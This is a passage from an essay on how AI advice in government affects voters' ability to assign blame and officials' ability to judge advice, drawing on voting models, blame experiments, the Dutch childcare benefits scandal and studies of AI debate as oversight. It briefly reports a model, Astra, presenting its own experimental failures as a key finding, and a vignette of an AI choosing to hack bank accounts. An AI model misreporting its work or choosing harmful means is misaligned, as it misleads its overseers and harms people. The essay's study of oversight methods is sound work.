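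With either solution, the voter doesn't need to know why a result was poor. The voter treats a minister the same way whether the minister was lazy, unlucky or badly advised by a language model.

The model's weakness is that it ignores differences between politicians. Fearon argues that voters who think about the future will choose whoever they expect to govern better, whatever happened in the past. A threat to remove a capable minister over one bad result is then hard to believe if her opponent looks worse. Results matter only for what they reveal about her.

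### What a failure reveals

Bayes' rule shows how much a failure should change a voter's mind. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a minister is competent. A competent minister's decisions fail with probability 0.2 and an incompetent one's with probability 0.6. After a failure, the chance that the minister is competent is:

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25

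One failure has halved the voter's confidence. Now suppose that three decisions in four follow AI advice, which fails 40% of the time whoever the minister is. The minister still makes the fourth decision herself. The chances of failure become:

- competent: 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.35
- incompetent: 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45

After a failure, the voter's confidence falls only to 0.175 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.44. Failures still happen 40% of the time on average, but the voter learns much less about the minister from each one. If failures were independent, it would take four in a row to bring the voter's confidence down to about 0.27. The voter also learns less from a success, which used to raise confidence to 0.67 and now raises it to 0.54.

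This depends heavily on the assumption that both kinds of minister get equally bad advice. The table changes that assumption in two ways.

| Situation | Failure if competent | Failure if incompetent | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| AI advice fails 40% of the time for both | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| AI advice fails 10% of the time for both | 0.125 | 0.225 | 0.36 |
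| Competent minister's tool fails 30% of the time, incompetent minister's 50% | 0.275 | 0.525 | 0.34 |

More accurate advice leads to fewer failures, and a larger share of them come from the minister's own decisions, so voters learn more about the minister from each one. In the last row, competent ministers choose better tools, so a failure of the tool also counts against the minister. Competent ministers might also be better at rejecting bad advice, which would have a similar effect.

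Disclosing which decisions followed AI advice would also help. A failure of the minister's own judgement would then lower voters' confidence to 0.25, as it did before. In the example where both kinds of minister get the same advice, a failure of that advice would leave their confidence at 0.5. Without disclosure, voters cannot tell the two kinds of failure apart, so their confidence after either one is 0.44.

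### Punishing the failure anyway

A voter who follows Ferejohn's rule can ignore this arithmetic. If voters always remove a minister after a failure, a competent minister whose AI advice fails 40% of the time has a 35% chance of losing office. If she tests several tools and finds one that fails 20% of the time, that chance drops to 20%. For an incompetent minister, the same change would lower the chance of losing office from 45% to 30%. Both reduce their risk by 15 percentage points, so both have the same reason to test.

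Voters could also punish a minister for choosing a tool carelessly, even before it fails. This requires more information, because they would have to know whether she had tested it.

It is less clear that voters would carry out the threat to remove a minister who fails. Suppose the challenger has a 0.4 chance of being competent. Without AI, a failure lowers the minister's chance to 0.25, so a voter who wants the more competent candidate will replace her. With AI advice, her chance after a failure is still 0.44, so the same voter will keep her. If voters removed her anyway, her replacement would be slightly less likely to be competent, but future ministers would have more reason to believe the threat.

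Real voters are probably somewhere in between. They often punish governments for a bad economy, which governments only partly control, and this looks more like Ferejohn's rule than a careful judgement of competence. But they also vote for parties they have supported for years, and that loyalty can outweigh a small loss of confidence more easily than a large one.

Punishing AI failures more harshly than human ones can give a minister good reason to keep a less accurate method. For example, she might have to choose between officials who get 20% of decisions wrong and an AI tool that gets 10% wrong. If voters always remove her for an AI failure but do so only one time in three for a human failure, then for each decision she has a 10% chance of losing office with the tool and about a 7% chance with the officials.

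### Whether voters know whom to blame

Voters can only punish a government if they hold it responsible. Earlier comparisons between countries had found only weak and inconsistent effects of the economy on votes for governing parties. Powell and Whitten (1993), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, analysed 102 elections in 19 industrialised democracies and argued that these comparisons had left out politics. They concluded that the economy's effect depends partly on the government's ideological image, its electoral base and *clarity of responsibility*, meaning how easily voters can tell who is in charge.

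Responsibility is clearer when one united party governs alone than when several parties share power. Surveys in 27 European countries suggest that voters are also better able to hold a government to account for public services when it is cohesive and they can identify it.

In *Rules, Institutions and the Economic Vote*, Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2017) criticise the evidence for this theory, objecting that almost all of the research splits its data into smaller samples and analyses each separately. A difference between two small samples can easily be due to chance.

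AI blurs responsibility differently from a coalition, because voters who are unsure which coalition partner to blame can switch from one to another, but they cannot vote against a scoring tool or its supplier. A minister who blames the supplier may still confuse voters about what went wrong. Whether shifting blame in this way protects her depends on how people assign it, which researchers have tested.

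### Experiments on blame

The most relevant experiments are in Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy's *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024). Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian in another crash. In one version the judge decided alone. In the others, an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both advised the judge, who either followed a recommendation of probation or rejected a recommendation of prison.

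The first study combined two representative American samples, one with 923 people who had passed attention checks and one with 1,842. Participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm more than a judge who decided alone, by about 9% of the length of the blame scale. They also blamed a judge who rejected the algorithm more, by about 6%. These effects are small, between 0.16 and 0.28 standard deviations across all the kinds of advice. Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result.

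The source of the advice made no significant difference. No version changed how likely participants were to vote for the judge, which is the closest the study came to measuring electoral punishment.

A second study, with 1,423 people, compared only the judge who decided alone with judges who followed or rejected an algorithm. The differences were in the same direction but smaller and no longer statistically significant. Ozer and colleagues also asked participants why people might blame a judge who follows advice. Many thought that the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and one pointed out that judges "hold the office". They estimate that this view accounts for about two-thirds of the effect of following the algorithm, but warn that the estimate is not very robust.

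Blame also varied with trust in experts. Among participants who read that the judge had rejected the algorithm, those who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least. A minister whose supporters distrust experts may therefore face little blame for ignoring good advice.

The results contradict the fear that algorithms give officials political cover, at least with the public. The Kentucky bail judges may still have been right to expect cover, because they may have been thinking of newspapers or the state legislature. A fatal crash is also quite different from a wrongly refused benefit, because everyone who read the story knew that the judge had released the driver, while most voters will never learn which official approved a tool.

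*The Algorithm Let Them Do It, the Algorithm Helped Them Do It* reports, by contrast, that participants held a decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had contributed to the decision, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in the areas studied. They read about decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare whose results suggested bias. However, the AI lowered perceived responsibility only about as much as a human adviser would have.

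The two sets of experiments produced different results on whether advice reduces blame, perhaps because one described a tragic accident and the other a case of suspected prejudice. It is easier to believe that a biased tool misled someone than that a tool forced a judge to release a dangerous driver. More important here, people in both sets treated an algorithm much like a human adviser. The experiments therefore give a minister little reason to hope that AI will protect her from blame better than a civil servant's advice would.

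Research on more independent AI systems suggests that blame can move. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money. Participants rated the user's and the AI's blame from 0 to 100. In an experiment with about 160 people, the averages depended on who had chosen what:

| Who chose | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
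|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

A minister who tells a department to cut fraud, and lets a system work out how, resembles the user in the second row. But the comparison doesn't show that she would escape nearly half the blame, because much of the difference arises from the user in the first row deliberately ordering a crime. The users were also private individuals with no official duty to supervise anything. In another of the experiments, people saw the user as less of a cause of the harm when the story included the AI's developer, which gives ministers a reason to draw attention to the supplier.

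*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) measured trust and people's sense of control instead of blame. Its 1,198 British participants read descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions in which either people or AI did the work. The AI descriptions included clear benefits, and some also mentioned a risk, such as the government becoming unable to manage without the system.

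Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also increased people's sense that they were losing control. Reading about the risks as well reduced trust to below its level when people did the work, and raised the sense of lost control from 4.14 to about 5.4 on a seven-point scale. These effects are large, but they probably overstate the effect of an ordinary political argument, because participants answered straight after reading a paragraph about the risk, with no reply from the government.

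The measure of control included the statement that "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect one's life. People who believe this might vote against the government that brought in the system, or they might decide that voting makes no difference. Wuttke and colleagues did not test which, and the answer matters a great deal for whether governments still have reason to fear losing elections.

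### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays working parents a childcare benefit in advance. For more than a decade, its tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of these parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than they owed. If a mother received €12,000 in a year but couldn't prove she had paid €300 of her own share of the costs, officials could demand the whole €12,000 back. Many parents fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes.

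From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past cases to give applications a risk score. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show them why a score was high. For several years, the score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority found this discriminatory and unlawful.

The model helped choose whom officials would examine, but officials decided who had to repay, and they applied a very harsh reading of the law. They also investigated whole childcare agencies on suspicion of fraud and stopped payments to parents who used them, which they could do without a risk score. As with Robodebt, people made the worst choices. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayment demands for years and changed its position only in October 2019.

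In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*. The report criticised ministers, officials, the parliament that had passed the law, and the courts that had failed to protect parents. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Lodewijk Asscher, the leader of the opposition Labour Party, had stepped down the day before because he had been social affairs minister in an earlier government.

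Two months later, Rutte's party, the VVD, finished first in the general election with about 22% of the vote. It won 34 of the 150 seats, one more than in 2017. The four coalition parties together went from 76 seats to 78 and formed the next government, again under Rutte. The Socialist Party, whose MP Renske Leijten had done much to expose the scandal, fell from 14 seats to 9.

Voters were also weighing other things. The country was in a strict lockdown, and many people trusted Rutte to manage the pandemic. The election was already due in March, so the cabinet lost little time in power by resigning, and ministers stayed on as caretakers. Some voters may have felt that the government had already accepted its punishment by resigning.

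Voters who wanted to punish those responsible also had trouble knowing which party to vote against. Four parties shared power, Labour had been in the previous coalition, and parliament had approved the harsh rules. Pieter Omtzigt, one of the MPs who pursued the scandal most persistently, belonged to a governing party, the Christian Democrats. Dutch voters choose a candidate as well as a party, and more than 340,000 chose him, but his party still lost four seats. Voters could reward him for exposing the scandal, but their votes also counted for a party in the coalition that had resigned over it.

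There were too few affected parents to change which party came first, even if all of them had switched from the VVD to another party. The government estimated at the time that about 26,000 parents were affected, while a seat in parliament took roughly 70,000 votes.

The scandal may still have reduced the VVD's support. Polls in January had put the party at around 40 seats, and it won 34. But the case shows that a government can resign over a grave injustice and return to power within a year. The risk model made the scandal harder for parents to understand while it was happening, but by the election the committee had explained publicly who had failed, so confusion about the technology is a poor explanation for the VVD's success.

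### If elections were always too blunt

A sceptic could say that AI takes nothing from voters, because elections never allowed them to judge particular decisions. A Dutch voter in March 2021 had one vote to express a view on the lockdown, housing, taxes, climate policy and the tax authority. Nobody could have learned from the result what the country thought of a single demand for repayment from the tax authority. If Ana Reed votes against the government because it refused her housing benefit, the minister cannot learn her reason from the election result.

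The sceptic is right about single decisions, but politicians also act on what they fear voters will do, and they cannot predict which small failures will become national scandals. A minister who expects to lose votes over a bad tool has a reason to test it, even if voters end up judging her on something else. AI weakens this incentive if she believes voters will excuse her, but she has little reason to expect this, given the experiments on judges.

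Automation can also turn many small decisions into one large choice that voters can judge. Voters can't assess how hundreds of caseworkers handle benefits claims, but they can judge a manifesto promise to lower a risk score's cut-off from 80 to 70, or to switch the tool off. Such promises would make benefits decisions a better subject for an election than they used to be, provided the department publishes the cut-off and how many people it affects. Voters would also need to check that a new government kept its promise, since it would inherit the old one's software and contracts.

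The greater difficulty is that such a choice usually hurts few people. Ferejohn extended his model to voters with different interests and found that if each voter considers only how they themselves have fared, a politician can play them off against one another and satisfy only as many as she needs to win. Voters regain control if they agree to judge her by an overall measure, such as how the whole country has done. If lowering the cut-off leads to 7,000 more refusals, a minister can lose all 7,000 votes and still win. She is at greater risk if other people also hold wrongful refusals against her, just as people with secure jobs may vote against a government because unemployment is high.

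## When officials cannot evaluate the advice

Voters, committees and courts all depend on somebody in government being able to tell good advice from bad. In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber compared a ruler facing trained officials to a dilettante facing experts. Weber noted that Frederick the Great's officials in Prussia ignored his decrees against serfdom, which they saw as the passing ideas of an amateur. Rulers tried to cope by setting experts against one another in advisory councils, and Weber wanted parliaments to question experts under oath.

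The ruler Weber described did not understand the subject, but somebody in his government did. If an AI system outperforms a department's specialists, the minister may have nobody who can evaluate its advice.

### How a novice can judge an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He suggests five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. A novice may hear an argument without being able to follow it, so Goldman thinks the novice will mostly have to judge the experts rather than the question. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that trying to settle the question oneself is extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them such an advantage.

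AI makes some of the evidence officials use to judge experts less useful. A novice who cannot follow a technical argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman counts this as a modest sign of expertise, but warns that a quick, smooth reply may only reflect good coaching. A language model can reply smoothly to any objection in seconds, so its fluency is almost no evidence of expertise. The argument it gives may also not be what produced its answer.

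Agreement between advisers can also mislead officials. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would agree with him even if he were wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions where either answer is equally likely. If a second model makes independent errors at the same rate and agrees with the first, the chance that they are right rises to about 99%. If the second model is a copy that always agrees, the chance stays at 90%. Asking the same model twice can expose a random slip but not a mistake it always makes, and models from different companies may share mistakes because they learned from similar data.

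Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that his proof makes an illegitimate assumption. There may be exceptions among humans, since people who choose their guru carefully, for instance, provide some evidence by choosing him. A copy of a program does not provide this kind of evidence, because it did not choose what to copy.

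Bias is easier for an outsider to investigate. Goldman cites a finding that, among studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An official can ask whether the company selling an AI adviser also ran the tests cited in its favour.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a novice can often recognise a right answer once events have revealed it. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. A track record is easier to build for AI, because a department can put 1,000 old questions to a model in an afternoon and no human adviser would have time to answer that many.

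### Better than the experts and worse than the staff

In some subjects, checking a model's answer against an expert's is already unreliable. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and ordinary software, solved 49 of them for under $3 each on average. At first it seemed to have got several more wrong, but the experts rechecked and found subtle errors in their own solutions. An official who had relied on those experts' original solutions to check the model would have wrongly concluded that its answers to those problems were incorrect.

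The same model did much worse at ordinary office research. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from graphic design to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. They call this "still a failed task", since Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

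The gap remains in newer versions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met Epoch's employee standard.

These results are compatible because the tasks differed. Someone else had chosen the physics problems, and each had one right answer. Chandra and colleagues say that in their experience current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems or changing direction when a problem proves too hard. Epoch's tasks required more of that judgement. A government might therefore trust a model to calculate whether a flood barrier would withstand a four-metre surge, but still doubt its advice on whether to build one.

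### When to overrule a better adviser

Suppose an official has to decide before each storm whether to evacuate a town, which means predicting whether the river will flood it. She is right 70% of the time and an AI system is right 90% of the time. Each is equally accurate whether or not a flood is coming, floods follow half of all storms, and the two make their errors independently. Over 100 storms, they would on average do as follows:

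| | Official right | Official wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 63 | 27 |
| AI wrong | 7 | 3 |

The official and the AI disagree about 34 storms, and the AI is right about 27 of those, or 79%. The official gets 90 storms right if she always follows the AI, and 70 if she overrules it whenever they disagree.

Following the AI every time is therefore sensible, but it makes the official's own opinion irrelevant. She will now be wrong about the seven storms that the AI misjudged and she would have judged correctly. She may also lose the skill that made her right 70% of the time, and if the law gives her the decision, she is expected to consider it herself.

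She can do slightly better than the AI if she knows when she is unusually reliable. Suppose she grew up beside one stretch of the river, which accounts for 20 of the 100 storms, and she is right about 95% of those. If she trusts herself there and the AI everywhere else, she gets 19 + 72 = 91 storms right. But if she is overconfident and is right about only 85% of the storms there, she gets 17 + 72 = 89, fewer than if she had always trusted the AI. Overruling the AI helps only where she is more accurate than it is, and her confidence is not good evidence that she is.

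The 79% also depends on the errors being independent. If the official and the AI never made the same mistake, the AI would be right in 75% of their disagreements. If she had also missed every storm that the AI missed, it would be right every time they disagreed. The official could make her errors more independent of the AI's by making her own forecast from different evidence before she looks at its forecast.

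An official can have good reason to act on the less likely forecast. Suppose the AI predicts no flood and the official predicts one. There is still a 21% chance that she is right. If failing to evacuate before a flood is more than about four times as bad as evacuating for nothing, she should evacuate, even though the AI is probably right. She doesn't have to reject the AI's forecast to do this, because she is deciding how much risk the town should bear, and the forecast can't settle that.

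### Overruling the adviser to please voters

Politicians may also overrule good advice because it is unpopular. *Leadership and Pandering* (2001), by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, models this problem. In the model, an elected leader has private information about which of two policies is better, and voters initially favour one of them. Voters want a competent leader, but they may not learn how the policy turned out before they vote.

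In the model, a leader may *pander* by choosing the popular policy even though she knows it is probably wrong. She is most tempted to do this when the election is close and voters are unlikely to learn the policy's result before they vote. Stanford GSB (2011), the business school where Shotts teaches, summarises the lesson as "When in doubt, do the popular thing." If voters are likely to learn the result, the leader may improve her chances of winning by choosing an unpopular policy that works. In some cases she even gains from a policy that is both unpopular and bad for voters.

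A simplified example shows how much depends on what voters learn. A minister wants to approve 10,000 new homes beside a river, and the plan is popular. An AI system advises against it because of the flood risk, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that it is right. Suppose her chances of re-election are:

- 60% if she approves the homes and voters never learn whether that was wise
- 40% if she refuses and they never learn
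- 80% if they learn that she chose correctly
- 20% if they learn that she chose wrongly

If voters are certain to learn the truth before the election, she has a 38% chance of re-election if she approves the homes and a 62% chance if she refuses. If they are certain not to learn it, her chances are 60% if she approves and 40% if she refuses. Following the advice to refuse improves her chances only if voters are more than about 45% likely to learn the truth. A serious flood may not come for 20 years, so she will probably approve the homes.

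Better advice makes a minister less tempted to reject it. If she were 90% sure that the AI was right, following it would be in her interest once voters had a 29% chance of learning the truth. However, better advice helps only if she believes it, and a minister who cannot evaluate the advice has an easy excuse for doubting it. She can say that she exercised her own judgement, which people usually want from a minister.

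An audit office could look for pandering by comparing a minister's decisions with the advice she received. If she rejected the AI's advice 20 times and chose the more popular option in 18 of those cases, a committee should ask her why. The pattern would not prove pandering, since the system might give too little weight to something the public understands better. But if she overruled it on the merits, she should be able to give reasons other than popularity.

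### Keeping score

A department that can't check the reasoning behind advice can at least record what the adviser predicted and what happened. It should also record its officials' own predictions, because the calculation about storms can't be done without both error rates.

The department learns more by asking for probabilities than by asking for yes-or-no answers. It can then grade the answers with a *scoring rule*, a formula for comparing forecasts with results. One such rule, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower total is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

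Under this rule, an adviser minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its estimate honestly. Suppose an adviser estimates the chance of a flood at 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. An adviser that sounds certain about everything will soon have a bad score, even if its prose is convincing. This incentive matters only if the department uses the scores to choose advisers or the developer uses them in training.

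Unfortunately, it can take a great many decisions to tell a good adviser from a slightly better one. Suppose one is right 90% of the time and another 85%, and a department tests each on separate questions. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test that would find a difference between equally good advisers only 5% of the time. Statisticians calculate the number of questions each adviser needs roughly as follows:

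(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The number changes quickly with the size of the difference:

| Accuracy of the two advisers | Decisions needed from each |
|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | about 60 |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 |
| 90% and 89% | about 14,700 |

A benefits office can collect 680 decisions in a few days, but a minister who makes ten comparable decisions a year would need 68 years. The model would be obsolete long before then. Epoch, for example, tested Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Asking both advisers the same questions can reduce the number needed. About 150 shared questions might be enough if the other adviser also made every mistake the better one made, but it would still take nearly 700 if their errors were independent.

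A department could avoid the wait by testing models on old decisions, but the models' training data may include the outcomes. Chandra and colleagues found that most agents did about as well without access to the web or background papers, which suggests that they had memorised much of the physics literature. Similarly, a model trained on the inquiry into a failed dam would advise against building that dam, whether or not it could have predicted the failure. The tests should therefore use unpublished questions or events more recent than the model's training data.

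Somebody also needs to know the right answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes how physicists rechecked several standard tests of AI. For each case, a specialist checked whether the question made sense and the official answer was correct before asking whether the model or the grading program had made a mistake. A department that skips this step could reject its best adviser for disagreeing with a faulty answer sheet. Many policies will have no answer sheet, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the option the minister rejected.

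### Making two models argue

Officials could set one AI against another, as Weber's rulers did with experts. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two models argue for opposite answers while a person judges the debate. They hoped each model would expose the other's mistakes, so the judge could choose the right answer even without being able to find it alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the subject in general. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of up to 100 words.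 Others questioned a single model that argued for one of the answers, sometimes the false one.

| Source of advice | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One model arguing for one answer | 51% | 49% |
| Two models debating | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, with several judges and a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |

Debate helped judges choose the true statement, while a single persuasive adviser did not. Judges who felt very confident after a debate were more likely to be right. But judges who had just read a debate still chose the false statement about 40% of the time. An official who accepted advice that was right 90% of the time would do much better. Debate is therefore most useful when officials do not know how reliable an adviser is, or suspect that it is misleading them.

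The advantage may also be narrower than it looks. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but that change was far from statistically significant. The single-adviser experiment was harsh because it made the model defend a false answer half the time, which a real adviser presumably would not do. Still, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who use AI today usually have only one model's answer to accept or reject. It adds that in earlier experiments with human advisers, many judges went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

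Replacing the human judge with a weaker model would be cheaper, but the results were mixed. When GPT-5.2 judged the debates, its accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that could have been chance. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The opposite was true in more varied panels. A minister who consults several advisers could reasonably ask each for an answer before they discuss the question.

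Debate may become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four games in which a weaker system supervised a stronger one. For a given difference in ability, debate worked best of the methods tested, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Two copies of one model may also overlook the same problem, in which case neither will mention it. Someone also has to choose the two positions, and the debate will not help if the best option is left out. For example, a minister might hear arguments for building a flood barrier upstream or downstream when the town should be moved.

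### Checking one claim at a time

An official who cannot evaluate a recommendation may still be able to check some of the factual claims behind it. For example, an official who cannot judge whether a flood barrier should be built can easily check the claim that the river has risen above four metres 11 times since 1950, if the records exist.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats this as a series of rounds in which a person tests a model's claims. The result is more trustworthy when the checks rarely pass false claims and the person rarely makes mistakes in carrying them out. Suppose advice relies on 20 separate claims, each with a 99% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is false is 18%, which may surprise an official who has heard that the model is 99% accurate. If she checks every claim, makes a mistake in 5% of checks, and misses 10% of false claims even when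 she checks properly, she would catch about 85% of false claims. The chance that at least one remains in the advice would then fall to about 3%.

Checking claims is a large improvement, and an ordinary official can do it. But it doesn't show whether the conclusion follows from those claims. In Epoch's experiment, an official could have confirmed that 22% of the runs produced no answer, but Astra drew the wrong conclusion from that number. Asking what else could explain it might have exposed the mistake, but only if somebody knew enough to recognise the explanation. Checking claims also can't reveal an option that the advice leaves out.

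### Trying the advice on a small scale

A trial lets officials judge advice by its results. Goldman similarly points out that a customer who knows nothing about air conditioning can still tell whether the room gets cooler after a repair engineer visits.

Suppose officials don't fully understand a new method that an AI system recommends for checking housing benefit claims. The department could use it in 20 randomly chosen offices out of 200, keep the old method elsewhere, and have experienced staff recheck a sample of refusals from both groups. If the new method cuts wrong refusals from 5% of claims to 3%, the department would need to examine about 1,500 claims from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and more if offices differ a lot. It should also decide in advance what result would end the trial.

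A trial can also make pandering less attractive, because it raises the chance that voters will learn before they vote whether unpopular advice was right. Bad advice could still harm claimants, so the department should compensate those whom the new method wrongly refuses and correct their cases quickly. The trial has to be reversible in practice. If, after six months, the department dismisses the staff who know the old method before the result is known, it will struggle to go back to that method if the trial fails.

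Trials are least useful for the decisions that worry people most. A government can't run a randomized trial of going to war, and a storm severe enough to test a flood barrier may not come for decades.

### Leaving the choices of value to elected people

No track record or trial can determine how many needless evacuations are worth one avoided disaster. An AI system's advice not to evacuate depends on an answer to that question as well as on a forecast, and the minister may not realise this.

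She can separate them by asking for the probability of a flood instead of a recommendation. Suppose Parliament or the minister decides that failing to evacuate before a flood is nine times as bad as evacuating for nothing. The town should then evacuate whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. Nobody needs to know about rivers to choose between these numbers, and a voter can object to either.

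This division of labour suits what each side is good at, but the two jobs cannot always be separated, because somebody has to decide which harms to count before the AI can estimate them. A forecast of the "damage" from a flood may include the price of houses but leave out the residents who would never return to them. Officials could therefore ask how the recommendation would change under several sets of values. If the system recommends the barrier under all of them, the minister can rely on it with more confidence. If the recommendation changes when she gives weight to people who rent their homes, the choice is political and she should take it to Parliament.

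### Answering for the choice of adviser

Suppose the official in charge of evacuations follows a well-tested system that wrongly predicts no flood, and people lose their homes. A committee could fairly ask why she chose the system, how she tested it on similar rivers, who scored those tests, and what would have made her stop using it, but it could not fairly blame her for missing a forecast error that no specialist could have found.

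She had control over those matters and could have learned what she needed to know, so she meets the usual conditions of responsibility for them. They also make a great difference, since Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems and the weakest agent, GLM 5.3, solved 21. Parliament already treats ministers in much this way when they rely on a chief medical officer. It can criticise a minister for appointing someone unqualified, even though it doesn't expect ministers to read X-rays themselves.

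An official who cannot evaluate advice can still use past results to choose an adviser. She does not need to understand flood forecasts to check how often the river flooded as predicted, provided she has enough forecasts and nobody has chosen only the successful ones. Without such a record, choosing an adviser takes expertise too. An official who cannot judge hydrology may be equally unable to judge a test of hydrological models, and if she hires somebody to do that, she has to judge that person.

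Another objection is that "we tested it" could become as convenient an excuse as "the system recommended it". The committee can guard against this by judging the official's policy over many decisions. Even if she does everything right, a system that is 90% accurate will be wrong about 10 storms in 100, and punishing her for each error would teach her to order needless evacuations. But if the system was wrong about 25 and she kept using it, having tested it before she bought it is a poor defence. She also remains responsible for the threshold at which the town evacuates, because she could have understood and changed it.

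When the law entitles someone to the reasons for a decision, officials must do more than answer for the adviser. They cannot lawfully refuse anyone a benefit on the ground that "the system is right 90% of the time". Answering for the adviser therefore suits forecasts and general policy much better than decisions against individuals.

Testing also fails for a decision that a government will make only once. A minister who commits £2 billion to a flood barrier on an AI system's advice may have no comparable decisions to test it on and no way to run a trial. She cannot answer for the content of the advice, and may have done little testing that she could answer for. She can still choose a design that engineers could later make taller, and use other AI models and outside engineers to look for flaws in the plan. If nobody in government can evaluate the advice even then, she should tell Parliament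 before it votes on the money.
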